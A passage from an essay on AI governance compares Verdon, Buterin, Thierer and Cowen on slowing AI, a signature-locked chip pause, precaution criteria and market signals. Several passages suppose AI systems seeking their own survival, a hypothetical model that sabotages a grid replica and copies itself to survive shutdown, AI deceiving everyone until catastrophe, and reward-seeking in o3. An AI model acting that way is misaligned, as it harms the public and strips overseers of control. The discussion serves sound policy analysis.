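Signs that AI systems wanted to survive might not persuade him to slow down either. He says current systems have little interest in their own survival, and compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. If that changed, he would worry that threats to unplug AI systems or bomb data centres would start a war with the machines. He would want to align human interests with those of machines, as well as the reverse. Proof that AI had become extremely powerful would strengthen his case against central control, because a monopoly on more powerful AI would be more dangerous.

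Later in the Manifold interview, however, Verdon said that he had once wanted no central control at all but now thought some balance was important. He argues that because little information reaches the people at the top, they should send only a few simple instructions back down. His example is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which sets an interest rate and leaves most other decisions to companies. He also said that he created Beff Jezos as an extreme character to counter the fear of AI that he thought dominated the San Francisco Bay Area. His slogans may therefore be a poor guide to what he would accept in a negotiation.

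### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The d in d/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, provided these technologies don't give central authorities more power. He illustrates this in *d/acc* (2025) with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Scientists identify the virus, and people update their pocket air testers to detect it. Buildings already have good air filters, so each patient infects fewer people. When 60 percent of people also wear masks when their testers warn them and stay home if infected, each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies out.

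Buterin argues that the decentralised acceleration e/acc favours could end in the dictatorship it was meant to prevent. In a world where attack is easier than defence, spreading technology widely leaves everyone at constant risk of catastrophe, and people may turn to a protector who takes power permanently. He adds that e/acc has no good answer to the danger that AI systems could take power from humans as a whole. *Erdscribe*, a site that summarises his posts, quotes him in 2026 as still opposed to "undifferentiated acceleration".

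Buterin doesn't want to stop technology, though. Like Verdon, he thinks delay does great harm and that countries that secretly cheat on a slowdown will get ahead. He thinks slowing down can work for a while, as it has so far with nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever. He is also wary of safety measures that depend on central control, because central authorities can make mistakes too. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

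The weak point of d/acc is timing. AI safety researchers told Buterin that his defences might be a good plan if strong AI were 50 years away, but that it might arrive in three years, and superintelligence three years after that. He called this the most compelling criticism he had received, so he asked himself which rules he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might be five years away.

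### The soft pause

Buterin would start with legal liability, which lets people sue those who harm them. He would hold users of AI liable, along with companies that build it or offer it as a service. He also suggests liability for owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a strong reason to secure it. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would support what he calls a soft pause.

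The aim would be an ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Buterin notes that governments could do this by registering AI hardware and verifying its location, but he prefers to build the control into the chips:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in every piece of industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Three major international bodies each issue a digital signature once a week. At least one of them must have no military ties.
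3. The hardware keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work for every device, so the bodies can't keep some machines running and stop others.

*Can hardware save us from software* describes the wider family of such controls, including "offline licensing", in which chips need a regulator's cryptographic permission to operate. Unlike the others, Buterin's version doesn't let anyone license chips individually. He wants this because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligent AI disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. A shared signature makes an exemption technically difficult. The bodies could also publish each signature on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, so they couldn't secretly give it to a favoured user.

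The 90 to 99 percent figure reflects how much hardware has the lock. A refusal to sign would stop all the locked machines, while laptops, phones and other unlocked devices would keep running. Buterin accepts this because he doesn't want officials to put kill switches in people's laptops or impose harsh measures on small countries.

Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop AI. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, through error or political pressure, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 14 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, since a year requires 156 signatures). One body could also threaten to shut down the world's AI unless it got something it wanted. Requiring only two signatures would reduce the yearly chance of a stoppage to below 0.02 percent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running when the third had seen a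 real danger.

Verdon's fear of central control therefore applies to this plan, but less than to the world government he imagines. The three bodies couldn't use the switch to keep industrial AI for themselves, because it would stop their own machines too. The switch also sends a single instruction, run or stop, which is even simpler than the Federal Reserve's interest rate. By Verdon's own test, that is about as little control as a central authority could have, though he might still object to who holds it.

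Cheating is a bigger problem. If a pause stopped 98 percent of the world's compute and one government secretly kept half of the remaining 2 percent, that government's share of the compute still running would jump from 1 percent to 50 percent. The pause would then create the dangerous gap that Verdon warns about and reward the government that broke the agreement. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would have to be good enough to find fairly small stocks of hidden chips.

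Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a critic called the pause "naive" without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. The lock reduces the need for force, since hardware that receives no signature stops by itself. But governments would still have to make every major chip manufacturer install it, and someone would have to act against a country that refused.

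A pause would also slow discovery. By Verdon's formula, a 99 percent cut in the number of AI minds would mean 99 percent fewer discoveries by AI for as long as it lasted. The cut would affect AI that helps people design vaccines and repair software, which are the defences Buterin wants the pause to allow time for. Humans would have to do more of that work themselves. Buterin thinks they could, because a year of urgent effort can achieve as much as a century of complacency.

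Buterin offers the pause as a temporary measure. He expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do now, and the lock wouldn't cover laptops. Better training methods could also weaken it. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, they could still train it during a 90 percent cut. Buterin still thinks hardware limits are more durable than rules based on the cost of training. He cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train, far below the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047.

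Unlike Andreessen, who wants America to win, Buterin wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. He rejects a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China accept a limit on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this would combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power.

### The debate over slowing down

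The two men met on 25 March 2026 on the a16z crypto show, a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz. In the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the discussion of whether to slow AI starts about 54 minutes in and lasts roughly eight minutes, according to the episode guide. Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and the software founder Shaw Walters also took part.

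Buterin said he wasn't against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to Coinlive, he thought AGI would be safer if it arrived in eight years rather than four. He said a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would be unacceptable. He also argued that more computing power can't speed up the kind of progress that takes account of people's individual circumstances, and pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless.

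Verdon replied that broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly, according to a summary of the debate by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If many groups have strong AI, no single group can dominate the others. A slowdown would give the groups now in the lead more time to secure their position, especially if they also helped write the rules.

Buterin thinks the safety gained from waiting is worth more than four years of progress but less than 400. That range is wide, but it rules out both refusing to wait at all and a permanent ban. Verdon, by contrast, told Hsu that nobody could even estimate what the world would lose by stopping AI. Without an estimate, he can't say how much risk would outweigh that loss.

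Verdon and Buterin may agree more on whether slowing AI down is possible than on whether it is desirable. Buterin doubted whether humanity could choose the eight-year path, and Verdon doubts that China and the United States would keep an agreement to pause. But Buterin concludes that people should try to create a way to slow down, while Verdon wants to make sure that as many people as possible have strong AI.

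### What would justify building the switch

Buterin is much clearer about when to use the switch than about when to build it. He would want to slow down after warning signs that AI close to superintelligence was "starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage". This condition could be met before any damage happened. The developer would probably see the signs first, so the three bodies would need either access to its systems or a rule requiring it to tell them. They would also need to act quickly. Hardware that had just received its signatures could run for another week, which might be too long if an AI system were already spreading between computers.

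Buterin says he would have to be convinced that liability wasn't enough before he supported building the switch. He doesn't say what would convince him, but he acknowledges two of liability's limits. It doesn't solve the problem of militaries, which he considers the most likely cause of a disaster, and users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Even a large company couldn't pay for one that killed millions of people. So it seems he could support the switch before liability failed in practice, as soon as he thought superintelligence was near enough and dangerous enough.

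Building the locks should require much less evidence than using them, because building them costs much less. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000, a pause 10 and the locks 0.1, and that a pause would prevent the catastrophe half the time. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 percent, because 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10. If a real warning raised that chance to 30 percent, pausing would bring a net gain of 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 140. The locks would therefore be worth building if the chance of ever seeing such a warning exceeded about 0.07 percent (0.1 ÷ 140).

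Verdon would say this leaves out the largest danger, that someone seizes the switch and uses it to rule. If that would be as bad as the catastrophe and the locks made it 1 percent more likely, their expected harm would rise from 0.1 to 10.1. The chance of a warning would then have to be above 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show where the two men disagree. To support the locks, Buterin needs some reason to expect a dangerous moment, while Verdon needs some reason to believe that nobody could abuse them.

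Researchers could collect evidence on both points before any emergency. They could put locks in a few chips and pay security experts to try to remove the locks, forge the signatures or keep a machine running without signatures. Governments could choose the three bodies and publish the rules for withholding a signature. If the experts broke the locks easily, or if governments couldn't agree on bodies that rivals trusted, there would be a good reason not to build the system.

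The locks would also take years to become useful, because the world already has many AI chips without them. If total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and every new industrial chip has a lock, the old chips' share after *t* years is 1/*gᵗ*. A 90 percent cut in compute would be possible only once that share fell to 10 percent, which would take 3.3 years if compute doubled every year. Falling to 1 percent would take 6.6 years. If compute tripled every year, the share would reach 10 percent in 2.1 years and 1 percent in 4.2. The wait would be shorter if companies retired old chips early, and longer if consumer hardware grew.

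In January 2025, Buterin wrote about a world in which superintelligence might be five years away. To have a 90 percent cut ready by January 2030, governments would have needed to require the locks by about September 2026 if compute doubles every year. If it triples every year, they have until late 2027.

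## Adam Thierer: harm that is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic

Buterin's switch would work only if rival powers agreed to install it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that they will ever agree to hold back their AI. He explains why in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), published three months after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

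Thierer asks how practical global controls would be, and whether they could create a different and even bigger threat to humanity's survival. Supporters of a treaty would have to answer both questions even if they proved that AI was dangerous. But he also describes the kind of harm that would justify acting early and names a technology that could cause it.

### Killer robots and the harm test

That technology is lethal autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which include drones, drone swarms and robot soldiers. Thierer writes that everyone would agree the risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic in nature", and that avoiding them may require some precautionary regulation. He writes this after mentioning scenarios like those in the *Terminator* films, so he might have meant only a robot uprising, but a note in the study's margin applies the same words to autonomous weapons in general.

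This is a large concession from a critic of precaution. When Thierer made it, no killer robot had caused a catastrophe, so his test can't require that the damage has already happened.

Thierer sets out this test in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. For the second edition, which the Mercatus Center published in 2016, he added a section on when precaution makes sense, because readers of the first edition had asked him about that most. He writes that "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm" could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". He gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments restrict for this reason.

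He restated the test in two essays, *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019) and *The Precautionary Principle* (2022), and then in the R Street study, but the criteria kept changing.

| Year | Where the test appears | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Book, main text | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic |
| 2016 | Book, table on the same page | The same four, plus highly probable |
| 2019 | Essay, on outright bans | Highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, potentially catastrophic |
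| 2022 | Essay | Tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic |
| 2023 | Study, on killer robots | Tangible, irreversible, catastrophic |
| 2023 | Study, closing list | Highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, *or* directly threatening to life and limb |

The "or" in the last row could mean that meeting one criterion is enough to justify precaution. Almost any safety rule would then pass, since even a kitchen knife directly threatens life and limb. If all six were required, very few technologies would qualify. Thierer probably intends neither reading, since he writes that precaution is "most justifiable" when harms have these features, which suggests a sliding scale.

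Thierer also considers how strict a rule is. In *How Much Precaution Is Wise*, he applies the full list to outright bans but finds permit systems, like those for large aircraft and new medicines, somewhat easier to justify because they delay innovation without ending it. A compulsory safety test before release would therefore seem to need less proof than a ban on superintelligence. Even then, he would want officials to compare costs and benefits and consider remedies other than regulation.

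### Objects and code

Thierer treats superintelligence differently from weapons because he thinks it is much harder to control. Officials can track drones and other robotic weapons as they track firearms, because all of these are physical objects. Superintelligence would depend on compute and, above all, on code, which people can easily copy and move. Thierer adds that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware, and that computing power, unlike enriched uranium, has countless harmless uses. Governments also want more computing power. In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Britain published a plan to promote AI, and it had recently set aside £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer.

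This argument is about enforcement and doesn't show that the possible harm is smaller. The distinction it draws between weapons and frontier models is also less clear than it seems. A self-guided drone and a remotely piloted one can have the same motors, camera and explosive and differ only in their software, so an inspector might not be able to tell them apart. Thierer admits that code also makes robots harder to control. The chips that train a frontier model, by contrast, usually sit in large buildings that are hard to hide.

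Thierer defended his view of compute at a September 2023 event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Congressman Ted Lieu said that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive chips, and that the power such systems use "can be seen from space". Thierer replied to proposals for compute limits by pointing out that China had 227 of the world's 500 top supercomputers and the United States only 118. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that those figures presumably counted machines with ordinary processors, which matter little for AI. He said American companies dominate the supply of the graphics chips that AI developers need, which gives the United States leverage.

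Thierer had a better example in Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates that was more than twice the size of Meta's best open model. Once a developer publishes such a model, anyone can copy it, and limits on training can't undo the release. Hendrycks therefore has the stronger case about training, while Thierer has the stronger case about what happens after release. Together, their arguments suggest that a rule on dangerous models has to apply before release, when Thierer least wants governments to intervene.

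He also accepts narrow export controls on AI hardware and software for clearly hostile countries, such as Iran and North Korea. He expects other sellers to undermine these controls unless many governments take part. But hardware controls make sense only if officials can track chips to some degree, so he must think some tracking is possible.

### Cheating and refusal

Thierer bases much of his case against binding treaties on the history of arms control. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored the convention. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and in early 2023 inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium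 had gone missing in Libya. Thierer reasons that if governments can't control physical materials, they will hardly do better with algorithms.

Some of these cases support Thierer's argument less than others. The Biological Weapons Convention, as he notes, has no real means of enforcement, so Soviet cheating is poor evidence of how a treaty with inspectors would work. The missing uranium is partly evidence in favour of monitoring, because without inspectors the world might not have known it was gone. Thierer also credits international efforts with helping to cut nuclear weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though he can't separate the effect of treaties from that of the weapons' enormous cost.

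A treaty can do good even when powerful countries stay out. Each country that stops laying landmines saves lives, whatever China does. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone, a treaty that bound 190 countries could still fail because one refused. Thierer's evidence about holdouts is therefore strongest against the treaties that people who fear extinction want, and much weaker against limits on autonomous weapons.

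Holdouts also make it dangerous to comply. A country that gives up a military use of AI may face an enemy that didn't. Thierer calls this "risk substitution" because the country has exchanged one danger for another. He concludes that no major power will restrict itself while its rivals advance. This would be a strong reason to reject a one-sided pause, but a weaker reason to reject an agreement with inspections, because inspections are meant to spare countries from having to trust their rivals' promises.

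### Controls that could be worse than the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed five ways to control dangerous technologies. Thierer thinks three of them might help against killer robots: restricting access to key materials, making wrongdoers more likely to get caught, and assessing risks more carefully. He firmly rejects worldwide surveillance to stop people before they can act. He asks who would run and pay for it, and doubts that it could cover every place where someone might do risky research. He adds that constant monitoring might deter scientists from useful work.

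Thierer worries as much about international control of AI succeeding as about it failing. A body able to watch every laboratory could also control what people say and where they go, and he told the Brookings audience that totalitarian control of technology is itself an existential risk. The economist Bryan Caplan and the investor Peter Thiel share this fear of a world government. It is a good objection to a plan that would monitor every scientist, but it has less force against inspections of large data centres, such as those Scher and colleagues propose.

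Thierer doesn't trust the United Nations to run a global regulator. He points out that Russia led the Security Council in 2023 while at war with Ukraine, and that North Korea had recently led the UN's Conference on Disarmament.

Thierer also worries about war. Where treaties fail, he expects countries to act alone or in small groups, as the United States and Israel probably did with Stuxnet, a computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. He warns that similar attacks on AI projects could escalate. But this danger also exists without a treaty, and may be greater, because a government that fears its rival's AI and has no agreed way to inspect it has more reason to attack. Thierer's question about bigger risks therefore also applies to having no treaty.

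He ends the study with a warning from history, Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. This counts against Russell's certainty, but it is weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose an optimist had put the chance of extinction by 2000 at 1 percent and a pessimist at 50 percent. The optimist would have given survival a 99 percent chance and the pessimist 50 percent, so survival favours the optimist by a factor of only about two.

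### The case for soft law

Thierer's alternative is mainly regular communication between governments, companies and researchers, though he admits that this sounds like a cliché. He thinks it builds trust and gives countries a chance to step back from a crisis, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. He accepts international agreements against some malicious uses of AI. He also favours small groups of countries, such as the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), because they can act faster than the United Nations.

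Thierer would leave most of the remaining governance to soft law. Professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers already write standards for AI, and they can revise them much faster than governments can amend a treaty. His model is the internet, whose engineers settled technical questions through "rough consensus and running code" instead of waiting for perfect agreement. He would even consider an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could audit developers and certify those that follow good practice, but its standards would be voluntary. He adds that soft law may be the only option even when a danger justifies stronger precautions.

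Countries often sign such agreements because they require so little. In February 2023 more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI. Thierer acknowledges that the call lacked substantive commitments and let each government interpret it to suit its own needs, but he still thinks such documents help shape norms.

The comparison with the internet also leaves out a difference in incentives. A company that ignores an internet standard mostly hurts itself, because its computers can't connect to anyone else's, but skipping a safety test saves a company time and money. Suppose two AI developers each earn 3 if both test their models thoroughly and 1 if neither does. If only one skips the tests, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each developer then does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 1. A voluntary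 standard doesn't change these incentives, but a fine of 2 for skipping would. If its rival tests, a developer would then earn 3 by testing and only 2 by skipping, and if its rival skips, it would earn nothing by testing but lose 1 by skipping.

Hendrycks described this problem at the Brookings Institution event, saying that developers would like to be more careful but fear that less scrupulous rivals would overtake them. Thierer accepts part of this. He said he was "all right with certain types of registration" and that safety standards should sometimes go beyond best practice. He also observed that companies make "voluntary" promises to the White House partly because they fear what will happen if they don't. Great powers face no such threat, so soft law is likely to be weakest among them, where international rules most need it to work.

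### Testing the adjectives

"Tangible" should be the easiest criterion to satisfy in advance. In *Permissionless Innovation*, it means that the harm is physical and not just psychological. Biologists can explain how a new pathogen would kill people long before it does, and engineers can do the same for a failed power grid. In the R Street study, however, Thierer also applies the word to the technology itself, calling drones tangible and code intangible. Software that switched off a hospital's ventilators would do physical harm even though it has no physical form. An AI model can therefore meet the criterion if it applies to the harm, but no model could if it applies to the technology.

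"Irreversible" presumably means that society couldn't recover or regain control. If it only meant deadly, every fatal accident would qualify. Developers can show part of this in advance, since they know that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testers can check whether a model copies itself to other computers or prevents its operators from shutting it down, but they can't show in a laboratory that a worldwide effort to stop it would fail.

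Thierer does not say how many deaths would make a harm "catastrophic". Specialists can estimate the toll of an engineered pandemic from past outbreaks, although their estimates would differ widely. They have no past cases for estimating the toll of a superintelligence, because nobody has built one.

The criteria that Thierer left out when he wrote about killer robots are the hardest to meet in time. The table in the Mercatus Center book contrasts "immediate" harms with those that are distant or have an unclear timeline, and most forecasts about superintelligence fit the second description. A rule that has to wait until the harm is close may come too late. If governments need five years to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors, but can start only once the danger is a year away, the damage will come four years before the treaty takes effect.

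Requiring harm to be "highly probable" would rule out some of Thierer's own examples. Very few people who wanted to buy uranium would be likely to build a bomb, but he thinks governments are right to restrict it. The possible harm is large enough to justify the restriction despite its low probability. The same reasoning could apply to AI, so a skeptic who accepts restrictions on uranium can't reject an AI rule just because disaster is unlikely.

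Taken literally, the phrase "everyone would agree" would let a single company or government veto any rule by denying the danger. Killer robots don't meet that standard. Thierer himself cites scholars who think robotic weapons could save lives by striking more precisely than soldiers do, and he reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, Australia and Israel oppose an outright ban. So he must mean something weaker, perhaps that most people would recognise the harm as terrible if it happened, even if they disagreed about how likely it was and what to do.

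### When a frontier model would qualify

Killer robots could pass the test in advance because people could already see how existing technologies might be combined to make them. Armies had armed drones, and engineers were making machines that could navigate by themselves. A frontier model would need an equally concrete path to disaster. At the Brookings Institution event, Thierer asked for a focus on "actual real-world harms" instead of ideas from science fiction. But a danger can still pass his test if it has appeared in fiction, since three months earlier he had made his concession about killer robots, which films had featured for decades.

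Suppose a testing institute builds a replica of the computers that control a country's electricity grid and lets a new model attack it 50 times. In 45 attempts, the model shuts down the grid in a way that would destroy equipment that takes a year to replace. In 30 attempts, it also copies itself to other computers and carries on after its operators switch off the original. Engineers estimate that a real attack would kill hundreds of thousands of people as water supplies, heating and hospitals failed.

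The deaths would be a physical and catastrophic harm, and the model's ability to survive a shutdown is evidence that people might not regain control. The model should therefore meet the standard that Thierer applied to killer robots. The institute and the developer could both see the result before release, perhaps several months earlier.

The experiment with the grid would support shared testing standards and an agreement not to use AI against power grids, since Thierer accepts agreements on malicious uses. It might also justify requiring a permit before release, given his view of aircraft and medicines, although he told the Brookings audience that he was alarmed by proposals for sweeping licensing regimes. Supporters of an international limit on training would still have to show that China and other rivals would comply and that the limit could be enforced without mass surveillance, and the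 experiment couldn't show either.

Thierer has opposed central control just as firmly since the study, including in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. That September, he and Nicholas Thielman attacked an American bill to ban superintelligence in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, also for the institute, arguing that the bill contained some of the most radical measures ever put before Congress.

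The history of killer robots suggests that the evidence for a treaty would have to come many years in advance. Campaigners founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and in 2023 Thierer wrote that everyone would agree about the danger. In November 2026, 17 years after the campaign began, governments still couldn't agree to start negotiating a treaty. If a frontier model met his test a few months before its release, there would probably be time only for the soft law he already supports.

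## Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson: formal models, market prices and liability

Thierer's criteria are hard to apply because he doesn't put numbers on them. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson prefer evidence that can be counted or priced. Cowen has asked people who predict an AI disaster for a formal model and for investments that match their beliefs. Hanson has written a formula for what AI companies should pay when their systems cause harm. Models and prices can exist years before a catastrophe, so this evidence is more likely than most to arrive in time.

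### Cowen's agnosticism

Cowen gave his general view in March 2023 in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", an essay on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with the economist Alex Tabarrok. The online newspaper The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also helped bring about religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, and he thinks nobody can foresee what AI will do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", treating extinction as one distant possibility among many.

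Cowen argues that waiting isn't a safe response to uncertainty, because the stable decades Americans are used to are ending anyway. He also fears that a delay would let China lead. He dismisses treaties in a sentence, writing that he doesn't think "any international cooperation options are on the table", since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He was judging the situation in 2023. In 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which are modest options of this kind. But Cowen didn't write that he would support cooperation if it became possible.

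The essay asks for neither a model nor a trade. Cowen made those demands in separate posts.

### A refereed model

In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (Marginal Revolution, April 2023), Cowen asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence. He wanted one with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" that worked towards showing that "the relevant risk is actually fairly high". GPT-4 returned a report on malicious uses of AI and a book by Nick Bostrom, and Cowen concluded that no such paper existed. He had also asked people who ought to know, and none could name one.

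Cowen thinks anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent or more should be able to show in a model how it would happen. He says a published paper would "go a long way to giving the idea more credibility", including with him. He accepts that the lack of such a paper doesn't prove the fears wrong and that top journals can be unfair. He suggests that authors post the referees' reports online so others can judge.

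A simple model of extinction risk is easy to write, but it settles little unless people also agree on the probabilities. Suppose extinction requires four steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, it acquires harmful goals, people fail to stop it, and the failure kills everyone. A pessimist who gives each step a 90 percent chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets a 66 percent chance of extinction (0.9⁴). An optimist who uses the same model but gives each step 30 percent gets 0.8 percent (0.3⁴), which is lower by a factor of 81.

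Calibration, or fitting a model to data, is therefore the harder part of what Cowen wants. Experiments such as the one that measured reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 could inform the second step, but nobody has comparable data for the last step. The Stanford economist Chad Jones has published a formal model of AI's existential risk in a leading economics journal. But Jones takes the size of the risk as given and asks how much of it people should accept in return for faster growth, which isn't what Cowen asked for.

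The demand also fits poorly with Cowen's agnosticism. If nobody can predict the effects of a radical technology, he has reason to distrust any model meant to predict them. He might answer that a model would at least make the reasoning clear enough to criticise. He took this view in 2025, when a critic found errors in the model behind *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. Cowen thought the episode showed why *AI 2027* should have been submitted for peer review.

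However, peer review often takes a year or more, and Cowen himself thinks AI changes too fast for slow institutions. In a March 2026 column, excerpted on Marginal Revolution (2026), he argued that an AI law passed in 2024 would already be badly out of date, because few outsiders worried about autonomous agents then. A model submitted to a journal in 2024 would have had the same problem.

A good model also wouldn't answer all of Cowen's objections. In a May 2023 podcast, posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state power.

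### Trades that match beliefs

Cowen also demands that people who expect disaster invest accordingly. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he suggested betting that some markets will fall or become more volatile, and said the profits could relieve suffering in Somalia for a few years before the world ended.

He renewed the demand in August 2026 and made it more specific. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far "out of the money" and to think of the cost as insurance. These options give the holder the right to sell an asset before a certain date at a fixed price far below the current one, so they pay off only if the market falls a long way.

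Whether it makes sense to buy a put option against an AI disaster depends on how much warning people expect as well as how much danger. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put that lets its owner sell at 60 within a year costs 0.5. If an AI disaster pushes the index down to 20, the put pays 40, so it is worth buying if the chance of such a crash is above 1.25 percent a year (0.5 ÷ 40). Someone who sees a 3 percent yearly chance of a visible disaster should buy it, but not someone who sees the same chance that AI kills everyone without warning, because the index wouldn't fall first.

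Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which owners of put options could profit. He argued in 2024 that if markets never fell before the catastrophe, no further evidence or reasoning would ever persuade another investor, which he takes as a sign of a weak argument. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty but also expects AI systems to deceive everyone until the end. A treaty requires governments to become worried in time, and evidence that could alarm a government should alarm some investors too.

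But investors could become alarmed without selling if they expected AI companies to make enormous profits for years before anything went wrong. In September 2026 Matthew Yglesias replied to Cowen in the newsletter Slow Boring that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay out if the stock market rises rapidly. Cowen writes that people's bets on a fall are the ones "that reveal your true soul". He doesn't count bets on a rise as evidence, because they can earn normal returns even if the investor's beliefs are completely wrong.

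Those bets can also pay off for reasons other than danger from AI. AI shares would crash if companies had spent too much on data centres and customers didn't come. In an August 2026 column for The Free Press, Cowen mentioned that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had lost $35 billion in two weeks in July. This didn't especially worry him, because he expected the technology to keep advancing even if some companies went bankrupt. By the same reasoning, a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that AI was dangerous.

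Personal trades, such as AI safety researchers buying puts, are weak evidence for a treaty because they show only that the traders sincerely believe AI is dangerous.

### Why extinction or rapid growth should raise interest rates

A market price is better evidence than one person's trades because it combines the beliefs of many investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. They first made the argument in a blog post. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* recommended the post in January 2023 and called them favourite thinkers.

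If people expect AI to make them much richer, they will want to spend some of that future wealth now, so they borrow more and save less. With more borrowers and fewer savers, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. If people instead expect AI to kill everyone, they have less reason to save for a future they may not see, so rates also rise.

A standard formula shows the size of these effects. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich. If *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of their spending and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, then

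1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*) / (1 − *p*).

If people discount the future by 1 percent a year, growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent a year, the rate rises to 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but the yearly chance of extinction is 5 percent, the rate is 8.4 percent.

In early 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such powerful AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about how soon it would come.

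The argument is seriously limited as a test of danger, because rates rise whether investors expect a golden age or extinction. A government that saw real rates reach 10 percent couldn't tell from that alone whether to restrict AI. The writer Nicholas Decker doubts that rates would have to rise. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), he points out that growth also brings better goods, as it did with televisions. If a dollar will buy something far better in 20 years, people may save more now, and rates could fall as AI approaches.

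The signal could also be small, about the size of a rate change that ordinary economic news can cause. If investors saw a 25 percent chance that everyone would die before a bond made its single payment in 30 years, they would pay about 25 percent less for it. That would raise its annual yield by about one percentage point, because (1 ÷ 0.75)^(1/30) ≈ 1.01.

### What rates have done since

Long-term real rates have risen a great deal. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that 30-year real yields in the United States were around 3 percent, near an 18-year high. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found in September that most of the rise in ten-year rates since February was in real rates. *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November, 10-year and 30-year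 real yields were at their highest in more than two decades.

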